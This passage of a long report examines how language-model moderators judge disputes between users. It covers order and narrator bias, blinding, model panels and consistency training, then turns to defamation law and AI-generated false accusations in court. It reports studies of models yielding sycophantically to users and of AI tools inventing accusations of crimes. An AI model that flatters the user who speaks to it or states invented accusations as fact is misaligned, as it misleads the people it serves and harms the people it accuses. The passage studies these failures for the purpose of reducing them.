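Swapping the letters matters because models can be biased toward particular letters. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) describes a small model that answered "D" to 54 percent of multiple-choice questions after one kind of training.

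The table shows two invented moderator verdicts. The first is about whose post breaks the rule against personal attacks, and the second is about who is more to blame for the quarrel.

| Letters | Shown first | Who broke the rule? | Who is more to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is D, B is Q | A | Q, meaning B | Q, meaning B |
| A is D, B is Q | B | Q, meaning B | D, meaning A |
| A is Q, B is D | A | D, meaning B | D, meaning B |
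| A is Q, B is D | B | D, meaning B | Q, meaning A |

In all four verdicts, the moderator found that B broke the rule, so the platform can hide B's reply. When deciding who was to blame, however, the moderator always chose the person whose account came second. A single run would have confidently blamed B, or A if the accounts had been in the opposite order.

Requiring four matching verdicts is stricter than averaging over the two orders, as Christian and Mazor did. The extra runs screen out some verdicts that match by chance. A moderator that picked A or B at random each time would give matching verdicts in half of all disputes over two runs, but in only one in eight over four.

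### How many verdicts would survive

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, provide the closest evidence on whether the order of the parties matters. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed, and gave language models the facts with arguments for both sides. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the model. The four-run rule would have left at least that share undecided, since a single change of winner breaks unanimity.

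Other tasks give a similar range. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping two summaries reversed between 24 and 53 percent of verdicts when the judge had to pick one. For three small models in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the range was 25 to 76 percent. Random variation explains only part of this. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), one model comparing edited images reversed 60.9 percent of its verdicts when the order changed, but 10.5 percent when the researchers repeated the question unchanged.

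*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order bias in five models, but it tested them on pairs of identical answers and let them declare a tie. It also subtracted preferences for the second answer from preferences for the first, so opposite errors could cancel out. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that a dispute between users A and B would get the same verdict in either order.

Discarding unstable verdicts also discards some correct ones. In Soumik's tests on pairs where one answer was plainly better, calling a tie whenever the two orders produced different verdicts lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 points. Some users with a good case would therefore get no verdict, and an honest accuser may feel that the platform did nothing.

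### What blinding leaves in

Four matching verdicts can all be wrong, because a moderator that rules for most accusers will do so whatever the order of the accounts or the letters assigned to the users. Repeating the question also adds no evidence about the money if neither account contains any.

The letters also can't hide who is accused. Whichever letter the accused gets, the accounts will show that this person collected the 4,000 dollars. Blinding can conceal who complained to the platform, which addresses narrator bias, but it leaves in place any effect of the accusation itself.

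Writing style also remains a possible source of bias. Soumik gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted with headings and lists. Four of the models strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57 percent of the time on average. If A submits a neat list and B an angry paragraph, A could win all four runs because of the layout. The platform can strip out formatting, but dialect is harder to remove. Kondapally and colleagues found that putting two people's writing side by side can make bias against a dialect worse.

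Blinding removes some relevant facts. If the platform has already warned A twice about contacting B, the moderator needs that fact before it judges the stalking claim. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes depends on knowing such facts. The platform could supply the fact without the names, for example by stating that Person D has had two warnings for contacting Person Q. Somebody has to decide which facts to put back, and a choice that favours one user will affect all four runs equally.

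Finally, the procedure needs two accounts. If B never answers, there is nothing to swap.

### Rewriting the accounts in the third person

A platform could instead have a model retell each account neutrally in the third person. Unlike replacing names with letters, this can remove formatting and dialect. But it also removes the exact words, which a moderator needs to decide whether calling someone a "stalker" breaks a rule, and the model may soften or omit parts of the account.

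Rewriting a dispute in the third person may not change the verdict much. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) took Reddit posts whose top comment had blamed the writer and compared models' judgments of each original with their judgments of a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means that rewriting made the judgments neither harsher nor milder overall. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, meaning the third-person version drew a harsher judgment 12 percentage points more often than a milder one.

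First-person wording alone hardly sways recent models on average, which is encouraging. It also means that rewriting an account in the third person can correct little, since a one-sided story remains one-sided.

One rewriting prompt in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) has a model call the original writer "the main person" and everyone else by their relationship or role, such as "the friend". A moderator reading the result would still know whose story it was, so labeling each person with a random letter would be safer.

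Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, report a much larger benefit from a "third-person perspective", with up to 63.8 percent less sycophancy. They told models to reason as someone called Andrew while defending a position in a debate against a user who kept disagreeing, but they did not rewrite any disputes. Qwen2.5 7B held its position for an average of 4.0 of five turns, compared with 0.8 under an ordinary prompt. GPT-4o barely changed, because it already held out almost to the end. The persona gave no clear benefit when the user's question assumed something false, for example if A asked why B kept the money when B hadn't. The persona might therefore help a moderator withstand a persistent user, but it doesn't hide who is speaking when the moderator first reaches a verdict.

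### Judging the arguments before the parties

A moderator can also assess each argument before it names a winner. This helped in *DRAssist*, but most of the respondents who deserved to win still lost.

Soumik's results are more positive, though they come from comparisons of chatbot answers. Models had to reason step by step and score both answers on five criteria. They judged each pair in both orders, and the result was a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and could be due to chance.

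A stricter version would show the moderator one argument at a time without revealing who made it. None of these studies tested that on disputes, and it would work better for some arguments than for others. For example, "The family never received the money" is stronger evidence from a family member than from a neighbour who heard it second-hand, so a moderator can't weigh it properly without knowing something about the speaker.

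A related precaution, supported by Isley and colleagues' results, is to settle the verdict before writing to the user. When they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to engage more warmly with the user's perspective, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, meaning its judgments moved in the user's favour. When the model gave its judgment first and then revised only the tone, the score was 0.48. Drafting a sympathetic message to A while still deciding about B may bias a moderator towards A.

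### Panels of models

If one model is biased, several from different companies might correct each other. That works only as far as they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel of k models is roughly:

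k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the models' errors. Nine models count as nine independent votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. Kohli measured 0.391, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes, just as four reports from one group chat are worth fewer than four independent reports.

On one dataset, a panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

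*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It used 21 combinations of model and prompt to label products for online shops. Together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but they still outperformed any one of them alone. Their errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from another company helped more than adding another prompt.

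A panel can therefore be useful, but only if the platform doesn't mistake unanimity for proof. The choice of members also affects the verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that a panel's make-up changed 18.5 percent of outcomes in tests with older open-weight models. If every member favours the narrator, voting won't remove that bias, so each member would still need blinded accounts.

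### Training for consistent verdicts

Developers can also train a model to answer the same way with and without a misleading cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat their own original answers when the user suggested a wrong one. The training raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted such suggestions from 86.0 to 89.2 percent, and the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 67.8 to about 80 percent. Neither model's accuracy on questions without a suggested answer changed by much more than a percentage point.

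Gupta and colleagues compared four versions of this training on two small models and found two weaknesses. The training made the models less likely to follow correct suggestions as well as wrong ones, by about the same amount. It also worked well when the suggestion came before the answer options, as it always had during training, but much less well when the suggestion came after them. When the suggestion was at the end of the prompt, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of the problem.

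The loss of correct suggestions would matter less for narrator bias, since the label "me" is never evidence about who is right. But A's account also contains evidence, and a model that learned to discount whatever the complainant says would be unfair to A. The effect of position is a more practical worry, because a moderator trained on complaints that begin "I'm A" might still favour a complainant who mentions it in the last line. Neither study trained or tested models on disputes between two people, so a platform using this method would have to run its own swaps to find out whether it had worked.

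### Letting the moderator say that it can't tell

Christian and Mazor's models had to pick a side, as did most of the others described here. Forcing a choice helps expose bias, but a model asked about the theft needs to be able to abstain by answering that the evidence does not allow a verdict.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* distinguishes a judge that answers "equal" in both orders, which the paper calls stable abstention, from one that answers "equal" in one order and names a winner in the other. In the neighbourhood dispute, four answers of "can't tell" would indicate that the evidence doesn't settle the matter, so the platform should ask for receipts. Two answers of "can't tell" and two of "B" would show that the moderator is unreliable on this case, so a person should review it.

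*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* also describes a more lenient rule, which keeps the winner if the judge picks it in one order and calls a tie in the other. A platform might accept that rule for hiding a post, but not for banning a user.

How well this would work is uncertain, because no study here offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer in a dispute between users who accused each other. "Equal" means that two summaries are equally good, not that evidence is lacking. The failures in *RuleSafe-VL* suggest that models may not choose "insufficient evidence" often enough. A moderator could also abstain unevenly, such as by demanding proof of the theft while accepting the stalking claim on B's word. To check, the platform could reverse who accuses whom in test cases and compare how often the moderator abstains.

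### What each method costs

The table compares how many model runs each method needs per dispute and what share of cases the method itself would leave for people. The percentages come from different tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Runs per dispute | Cases left for people |
|---|---|---|
| One blinded verdict | 1 | None |
| Consistency training | 1, after the training | None |
| Third-person rewriting | 2 | None |
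| Both orders must agree | 2 | 11 to 58% (Suttle and Lillis) |
| Four blinded runs must agree | Up to 4 | At least as many as with two orders |
| Nine models must agree | 9 | 68% (Kohli's main dataset) |

The platform can stop as soon as two runs disagree. If it swaps the order first, and the first two runs disagree in 11 to 58 percent of disputes, the average number of runs per dispute falls from four to between 2.8 and 3.8.

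Running the models costs little compared with paying people to review disputes. Soumik's two-run method cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, four runs on each of 10,000 disputes would cost between 20 and 300 dollars. At ten minutes per case, a reviewer would need between about 180 and 970 hours to review just the disputes that failed the order swap.

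A platform without that many reviewers would do better to save the swaps for the actions that do the most harm when they are wrong than to drop them and accept the first verdict every time. A single blinded verdict may be enough to lock the thread for two days, while a suspension should require all four runs and review by a person.

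## What defamation law requires of a platform, and of its moderator's own words

Defamation means telling other people something false about a person that damages that person's reputation. Libel is defamation in writing, which includes online posts. A platform may host a defamatory post by A or B, and its moderator may itself write something defamatory when it explains a decision.

### What makes a post defamatory

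In Delaware, a claimant must show that a statement was defamatory, referred to the claimant, reached a third party who would understand it as defamatory, and caused an injury, as Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. A's post easily meets most of these requirements, because A told the whole neighbourhood that B took money from a sick person.

Injury is often the hardest part to prove. Someone who believes that B is a thief may stop calling or hire somebody else without saying why. Delaware therefore doesn't require proof of financial loss for certain kinds of statement, traditionally including accusations of crime. Tennessee doesn't presume harm, but its courts accept humiliation or emotional distress as an injury. In England, the Defamation Act 2013 requires every claimant to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. An accusation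 of theft read by all the neighbours could well meet that test, but the same accusation sent to one stranger might not.

The law also separates facts from opinions. A statement is factual if evidence could in principle show whether it is true, so "B kept 4,000 dollars" is clearly factual. "Stalker" is factual if readers take B to mean that A follows B home, but closer to an opinion if they take it as a rude word for someone who comments on everything B posts. B's remark about jealousy is probably an opinion, since it is B's guess at a motive.

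An accusation can be defamatory even if it begins with "I think". The US Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false factual claim. English law protects an honest opinion only if the statement indicates what the opinion is based on and an honest person could have held it on the facts that existed at the time. German courts protect value judgements more than factual claims, but not without limit.

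Countries also differ on who has to prove what. In the United States, B would usually have to prove that A's accusation is false. The Supreme Court has required this since 1986 for claims against the press on matters of public concern, and many states apply the rule more widely. B would normally also have to show that A was at least negligent. If B were a public figure, B would have to show "actual malice", meaning that A knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

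English law presumes that the accusation is false, so A has to prove that it is substantially true. German law generally puts the burden on A too, because the criminal code punishes damaging factual claims that the speaker can't prove, and the civil courts follow the same rule. A German court can shift the burden to B if A was pursuing a legitimate interest and had checked the facts carefully.

If the evidence about the $4,000 is exactly balanced, B would probably lose in the United States and A in England. A moderator with a single instruction to remove "probably defamatory" posts could not follow the law of both countries.

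### In the United States, a complaint creates no duty

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. An accused user can therefore sue the accuser over the accusation, but not the platform that hosts it.

This protection continues even after the platform learns about the post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted fake adverts that listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number and offered offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats and sued America Online for being slow to remove the adverts. A federal appeals court ruled against him. It reasoned that if a complaint could make a platform liable, the platform would have to investigate every complaint or, more likely, remove whatever people complained about.

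Claimants have tried to get around Section 230 by suing over something other than publication, usually without success. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* describes a Delaware case with claims including negligence, defective design and failure to warn. The court held that Section 230 barred the claims because a user had created all the harmful content.

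Another part of Section 230 protects platforms that remove content in good faith. So when B complains, an American platform can remove A's post, leave it up or ignore the complaint, usually with little legal risk.

### The thread under English law

Section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website operator in England and Wales a defence if it did not post the statement itself. The accused person can defeat that defence only if they can't identify the poster well enough to sue, they have sent the operator a proper notice, and the operator has then failed to follow a fixed procedure. If they already know the poster's name and address, as a neighbour may, the operator keeps its defence without doing anything.

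Assume that A posts under a pseudonym. In the notice, B has to quote the post, say where it is, explain why it is defamatory, and identify what in it is factually wrong or unsupported. B also has to confirm that they don't know enough about A to bring a case.

If the notice arrives on a Monday morning, the operator has 48 hours to send A a copy, without B's name if B wants it hidden. If the operator sends it on Tuesday, A has until midnight on Sunday to answer. If A doesn't answer, the operator must remove the post within another 48 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays. If A wants to keep the post up, A must give the operator a full name and postal address, and say whether the operator may pass them on to B.

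When A does that, the post stays up. The operator tells B that A has refused and gives B the address if A agreed to share it. Otherwise, B can ask a court to order the operator to disclose it. The operator never has to decide whether B took the money.

A can start the same procedure over the word "stalker". Two procedures would then run, each with its own deadlines, and each user would be the complainant in one and the author in the other.

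### The thread under German law

German courts require more of the platform. The Federal Court of Justice set out the main steps in a 2011 case about Google's blogging service, on which a blog had accused a man of paying sex-club bills with a company credit card.

B's complaint must be specific enough that the platform can easily see the post is unlawful if the complaint is true. "This is slander" would probably be too vague, but "I gave the family all 4,000 dollars on 3 May" would be enough. The platform must then forward the complaint to A and allow a reasonable time for a reply. If A doesn't answer, the platform must remove the post.

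If A replies with a substantiated denial, the platform must pass it on to B and may ask B for evidence. If B sends nothing, the platform has no further duty to check. If B's evidence shows that the accusation is unlawful, the platform must remove it. In a 2016 case about a doctor-review site, the same court added that the site had to make a serious effort to establish the facts. The site should have asked the reviewer to describe the treatment in detail and send documents such as prescriptions. By analogy, a platform should ask A how A knows that the family never received the money, and whether anybody can confirm it.

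The table shows which steps a language model could perform.

| Step | England | Germany | A model's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check B's notice | Are all the required details there? | Would the post be clearly unlawful if B is right? | Can check for missing details, and give a first opinion under German law |
| Contact A | Forward the notice within 48 hours | Forward the complaint and ask for a reply | Can draft the message and remove B's details |
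| A doesn't answer | Remove the post | Remove the post | None, since a timer is enough |
| A defends the post | Check that A gave a plausible name and address | Check that A's denial is specific, then ask B for evidence | Can draft questions for both users |
| Final decision | Tell B that the post stays up | Weigh the reply and the evidence | Can summarise, but a person should decide |

A model is well suited to the English procedure, which mostly involves forms and deadlines. The last step of the German procedure is adjudication, in which the model reads B's complaint before A's reply. The experiments on narrators and on order suggest that who narrates and which account comes first could each tilt the verdict. A platform that uses a model for this step should at least hide who wrote each account and swap their order. It also shouldn't treat A's silence as proof that B is innocent, since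 A may have missed the message and the platform has to remove the post either way.

### When does a European platform "know"?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects companies that host other people's content. According to the law firm De Bandt, a host isn't liable if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content and promptly removes or blocks the content once it learns of it. The host must also play a neutral role, neither knowing nor controlling what it stores.

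A notice can provide that knowledge. Under Article 16 of the DSA, it must explain why the content is illegal, give its location, include a statement of good faith and, in most cases, identify the person complaining. But even a complete notice creates knowledge only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

That qualification matters for accusations. If B writes only that the post is a lie, the platform knows that B disputes it, but not that it is illegal. If B attaches a bank transfer and a thank-you message from the family, the illegality is much clearer, although somebody should still check that the documents are real. If B attaches a judgment against A over the same words, there is hardly any doubt.

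It is less clear what a platform knows when its language model has read every post. The model may have labelled A's post "accusation of theft, unverified" long before B complained. That label shows that the platform had noticed the accusation, but not that it knew it was false. A label such as "likely false accusation" would be riskier for the platform, because B could use it as evidence that the platform suspected the accusation was false and did nothing. So a platform has a legal reason, as well as a factual one, not to let its model guess who is lying.

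The DSA also requires platforms to handle notices carefully and objectively and to say when they have used automated tools. Users have the right to complain and appeal.

### Russmedia and the data-protection route

In December 2025, the EU's highest court made it possible to get around much of this system. An unknown person had posted an advert on Publi24, a Romanian site run by Russmedia. The advert falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The court reached the opposite outcome from *Zeran* on similar facts.

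In its summary of *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in the advert under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Sites like Publi24 must therefore identify adverts with sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the site must refuse the advert unless the person described has given explicit consent or another exception applies. Sites must also try to stop other sites from copying such adverts. The protection for hosts does not excuse them from these duties.

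*In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* (Keller, 2026) explains that a false post about a person is usually also personal data about that person. The DSA's notice rules apply if B complains about defamation, but B can instead complain about the same words under the GDPR and argue that the platform has no protection as a host, should have screened the post in advance, and should not tell A about the removal. Data-protection authorities and courts have already said that search engines generally may not notify the owners of pages they delist.

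Lawyers disagree on how far the Russmedia judgment reaches. Verfassungsblog (2025) reads it as abandoning notice and takedown for defamatory content that breaches data-protection law. Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?* says the same approach would probably apply under the DSA, although the case concerned an older directive, and that the reasoning could extend to ordinary posts. LexBlog instead emphasises the unusual facts, which involved a severe breach of privacy, sensitive data and a marketplace.

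A's accusation differs from the Romanian advert because the duties the court imposed concerned sensitive data, such as information about somebody's sex life or health. Whether B kept 4,000 dollars is not data of that kind. The most sensitive detail in A's post is that a neighbour is sick. If readers can identify the neighbour, that person might have a stronger claim under *Russmedia* than B does. An accusation of sexual abuse would be much closer to the Romanian case.

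Screening every post in advance could also give a platform knowledge it would otherwise lack. Tech Policy Press' *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* warns that a platform searching for sensitive data may come across other illegal content, including defamation, and lose its protection for that too. The risk is greatest when people do the screening.

### Can a moderation algorithm cost a platform its protection?

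The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-188/24 and C-190/24* (16 June 2026) held that online services are liable for content they control. The cases involved pornography sites and Coyote, a navigation app whose users share information about roadside checks.

Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) explains that a platform can keep its protection when its processing is purely technical and helps people find information. It may lose that protection if its algorithm decides, in the platform's own interest, what people see, under what conditions and in what order. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* reports that the court then applied the same approach in a case against Google Ireland.

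Conventus Law warns that any automatic system for recommending or moderating posts might now end the protection. If so, a platform that used a language-model moderator to reduce defamation could become liable for the defamation the model missed. Article 7 of the DSA is meant to avoid this perverse result. Under it, a platform doesn't lose its protection solely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. But the article doesn't clearly cover a platform that uses a model to hide posts for other reasons, such as to keep advertisers happy.

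In September, it was still unclear how far social networks could rely on EU liability protection, a question Brandstätter (2026) raised in *Does social media's liability shield still hold after recent EU court rulings?* English law is clearer on this point, because section 5 says that moderating users' posts does not by itself defeat the operator's defence. The UK also kept its own version of the older EU protection for hosts, as FSP Law's *ECJ clarification when smaller platforms risk losing the hosting exemption* notes.

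### Letting a model help write the notice

Most users don't know which law a post might break, so a platform could also use a language model to help them report it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested this with 450 people in Germany (*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, 2026). Each participant saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and used a reporting form modelled on Facebook's. They had to choose the law that each illegal post broke, explain why and recommend an action.

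A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested law with a short explanation, and the rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with no recommendation. For everyone with AI help, the researchers planted an error in the advice on one of the two illegal posts.

When the advice was wrong, 74 percent of people who saw arguments on both sides still chose the right law, compared with 46 percent of those who saw a single suggestion. When the advice was right, the figures were 82 and 87 percent, which is not a significant difference. People who saw both sides took a median of nearly four minutes, about half a minute longer than the others. Plausible errors misled people the most, and people were much better at rejecting a suggestion that had nothing to do with the post.

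Two trained raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the written reasons between any of the groups, including the one without AI. This is a serious limitation, because the platform needs those reasons to judge a notice. Participants also recommended removal very often. When the planted error was an overly broad law, 92 percent of those who saw both sides chose a severe action, as did 81 percent of those who saw one suggestion, though this gap could be due to chance.

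The experiment can't show whether such help would be fair to A. The illegal posts involved banned symbols, incitement, hate speech and drug sales, where readers can usually see what is wrong from the post itself, and none were defamatory. The researchers also excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence about false complaints.

A model helping B could explain the difference between an insult and a false statement of fact, and ask for dates and receipts. But it can't verify B's answers. If it turns "this is a lie" into three paragraphs of polished legal argument, the platform may mistake the polish for evidence. The model should therefore ask for facts and leave blank any that B doesn't provide. The form could also show B the case against removal, such as A's right to warn neighbours, before B submits it.

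### When the moderator is the speaker

Suppose the platform removes B's latest appeal for donations and its language model writes, "Removed because B committed fraud." Neither A nor any other user wrote that sentence, and a model isn't a legal person, so B would sue the platform.

In the United States, the first question is whether Section 230 shields the platform from liability. It covers information from "another" content provider, and it defines a content provider to include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that the answer depends on the system's technical details, and that AI should not be immune in every case. They examine the difference between systems that only quote existing text and systems that write new text. A notice that quotes A's post word for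 word has a better claim to protection than a new sentence that declares B guilty.

Henderson and colleagues also show how a model can turn an association into an accusation. An early version of ChatGPT said that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for stealing trade secrets. He hadn't been, but he had written academic articles about trade secrets. Similarly, a moderator that reads "B", "4,000 dollars" and "fraud" in a dozen reports could write that B committed fraud, even if every report only asked for an investigation.

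Even if another company built the model, the platform seems to have only a weak argument that the sentence came from "another" provider, because the platform wrote the prompt, supplied the thread and published the result under its own name. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer also discuss why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

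In England, the defence in section 5 would not help, because it requires the operator to show that it did not post the statement. In the EU, a German court has already rejected a similar defence.

### What courts have done with AI's false accusations

That ruling came from a regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had said that two publishers were known for fraud and subscription traps. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. The summaries combined material from several sources into a new text, and some of their claims appeared in none of the pages they cited.

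Google argued that it was only a host, that it should be liable only after being notified of an obvious violation, and that a label told users that AI had written the text. The court rejected all three arguments. It found that readers had no reason to check a summary that appeared complete and reliable. It also found that the publishers had notified Google twice in early February, first by letter and then through an online form. A search on 10 February, the court found, still produced much the same claims.

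The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. If a false claim appears only in the AI's text, the people who wrote its sources never made it. B would be in the same position as the publishers if A had written "B kept the money" and the moderator had added that B forged receipts. However, the Munich judgment is a preliminary injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

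American claimants have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an accusation that radio host Mark Walters had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). Walters sued, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025.

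The court ruled for OpenAI for three independent reasons (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because the journalist had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, Walters had admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

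Each reason would be weaker in a case about B. The neighbours would read the moderator's sentence as the platform's decision, and would probably assume the platform knew something they didn't. B is a private person, so B would normally need to prove only negligence. Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. B could point out that the platform could easily have named the rule and left out the verdict. If neighbours stopped hiring B after reading the notice, B would have suffered real damage.

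The clearest example of such damage comes from Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers cancelled contracts after Google falsely told them that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in March 2025, but the court doesn't appear to have ruled on liability yet.

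The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). He also sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including claims that he committed sexual assault and that women had accused him of stalking. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true.

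On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case against Google. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show publication, actual malice or damages, but it had not invoked Section 230. At this stage the court had to accept Starbuck's allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google defamed anyone. The court also put off deciding the effect of Google's warnings to users until there was evidence of who saw them.

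For moderators, the most important part of the ruling concerns notices. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared. Adams held that these letters could help show that Google knew its AI was producing falsehoods and did nothing. A platform could be in the same position if B appeals with a receipt and the moderator keeps telling people that B committed fraud. Starbuck will eventually have to show that the responsible people at Google had the necessary state of mind, which may be difficult when a machine wrote the words. B, as a private person, would usually not have to meet that standard.

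### State the rule, not the crime

A platform can avoid most of this risk by choosing its words carefully. The table compares some possible messages about the thread.

| Message | What readers will probably understand |
|---|---|
| "Removed because B committed fraud." | B is guilty. |
| "Removed because four members reported B for fraud." | B is probably guilty. |
| "Removed under our fraud rule." | The platform found B guilty. |
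| "Removed because collections need a receipt from the recipient. We have not decided what happened to the money." | B did not provide a receipt. |
| "Removed because A made a false accusation." | A is a liar, or at least wrong. |
| "Hidden because our rules don't allow posts that accuse private people of crimes, whether or not they are true." | A broke a posting rule. |

English law generally treats repeating an accusation like making it, so the platform would have to prove that B committed fraud even for the second message, which only repeats what others said. The third message cites a rule whose name is itself an accusation. Platforms could give such rules neutral names, such as "collections and payments".

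To defend the message about receipts, the platform would need to prove only that it has a rule requiring them and that B did not supply one. But the message must also be true. If the group has no such rule and the platform removed the post because it thought B was a thief, a neutral explanation would mislead B about the real reason and make it harder for B to respond.

Liability also depends on who receives the message. If the platform sends "you committed fraud" only to B, it normally isn't defamation, because nobody else has read it. But platforms often tell the people who reported a post what they decided. Sending the same sentence to the four people who reported the post publishes it to them, and they may well share it with the rest of the group. The platform might have a defence for messages to people with a legitimate interest in the answer, though malice would usually defeat it. It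 would be simpler to tell them only that the platform has acted on the post.

The model might not always follow an instruction to "avoid stating that anyone is guilty". A more reliable design would have the model return the number of the rule and the exact words that broke it. Ordinary software could then insert both into a fixed sentence that a lawyer has approved. B would get a less personal explanation, but would still learn which words broke the rule and that the platform had reached no verdict on the theft.

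### Silenced accusers and stranded accused

If a platform risks little by removing a post and much by leaving it up, it will remove true accusations along with false ones. The earlier threshold formula shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose wrongly removing a lawful post does the platform 1 unit of harm, perhaps by annoying a user, while wrongly leaving up an unlawful one does 19 units through damages and legal fees. The platform then minimizes its expected harm by removing any post with more than a 5 percent chance of being unlawful. This calculation leaves out A's loss and the neighbours' loss of a warning.

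People do ask for removals to which they have no right, and a guilty person has as much reason to ask as an innocent one. Keller, a former Google lawyer, reports that Google has received requests to delist nearly 7 million web pages under European data-protection law, and that by Google's own count, 3.2 million of them were legally invalid. Google can afford lawyers to refuse such requests, but a neighbourhood forum probably can't. Keller expects *Russmedia* to push platforms towards swift removal and advance screening.

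American law creates the opposite problem, because an accusation can stay online even if B sues A and wins. A may also be anonymous or have no money. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a defamation judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and the trial court ordered Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court overturned the removal order, with the leading opinion relying on Section 230.

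Defenders of Section 230 can reply that *Zeran* correctly predicted the effects of notices, and that Google's figures support this. That is a good reason not to make a platform liable whenever it receives a complaint, but a weaker reason to let it ignore a court that has heard the evidence, since the platform can obey a judgment without investigating anything.

The English procedure avoids some of both problems. A can keep the post up by taking responsibility for it, B gets a chance to sue the right person, and the platform doesn't have to decide who is lying. But to keep the post up, A has to give the operator a home address, which a court may later order the operator to disclose to B. If the accusation were about stalking or violence instead of money, fear of that disclosure could lead a truthful accuser to let the post be removed.

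## How automated enforcement has treated accusations of serious offences in practice

In the neighbourhood dispute, A accuses B and the moderator judges the accusation. Platforms also make accusations themselves. When Instagram bans somebody for child sexual exploitation, its owner, Meta, may have raised the suspicion, judged it correct and imposed the penalty, all automatically. The accused user then has no accuser to respond to, and often doesn't know what they are supposed to have posted.

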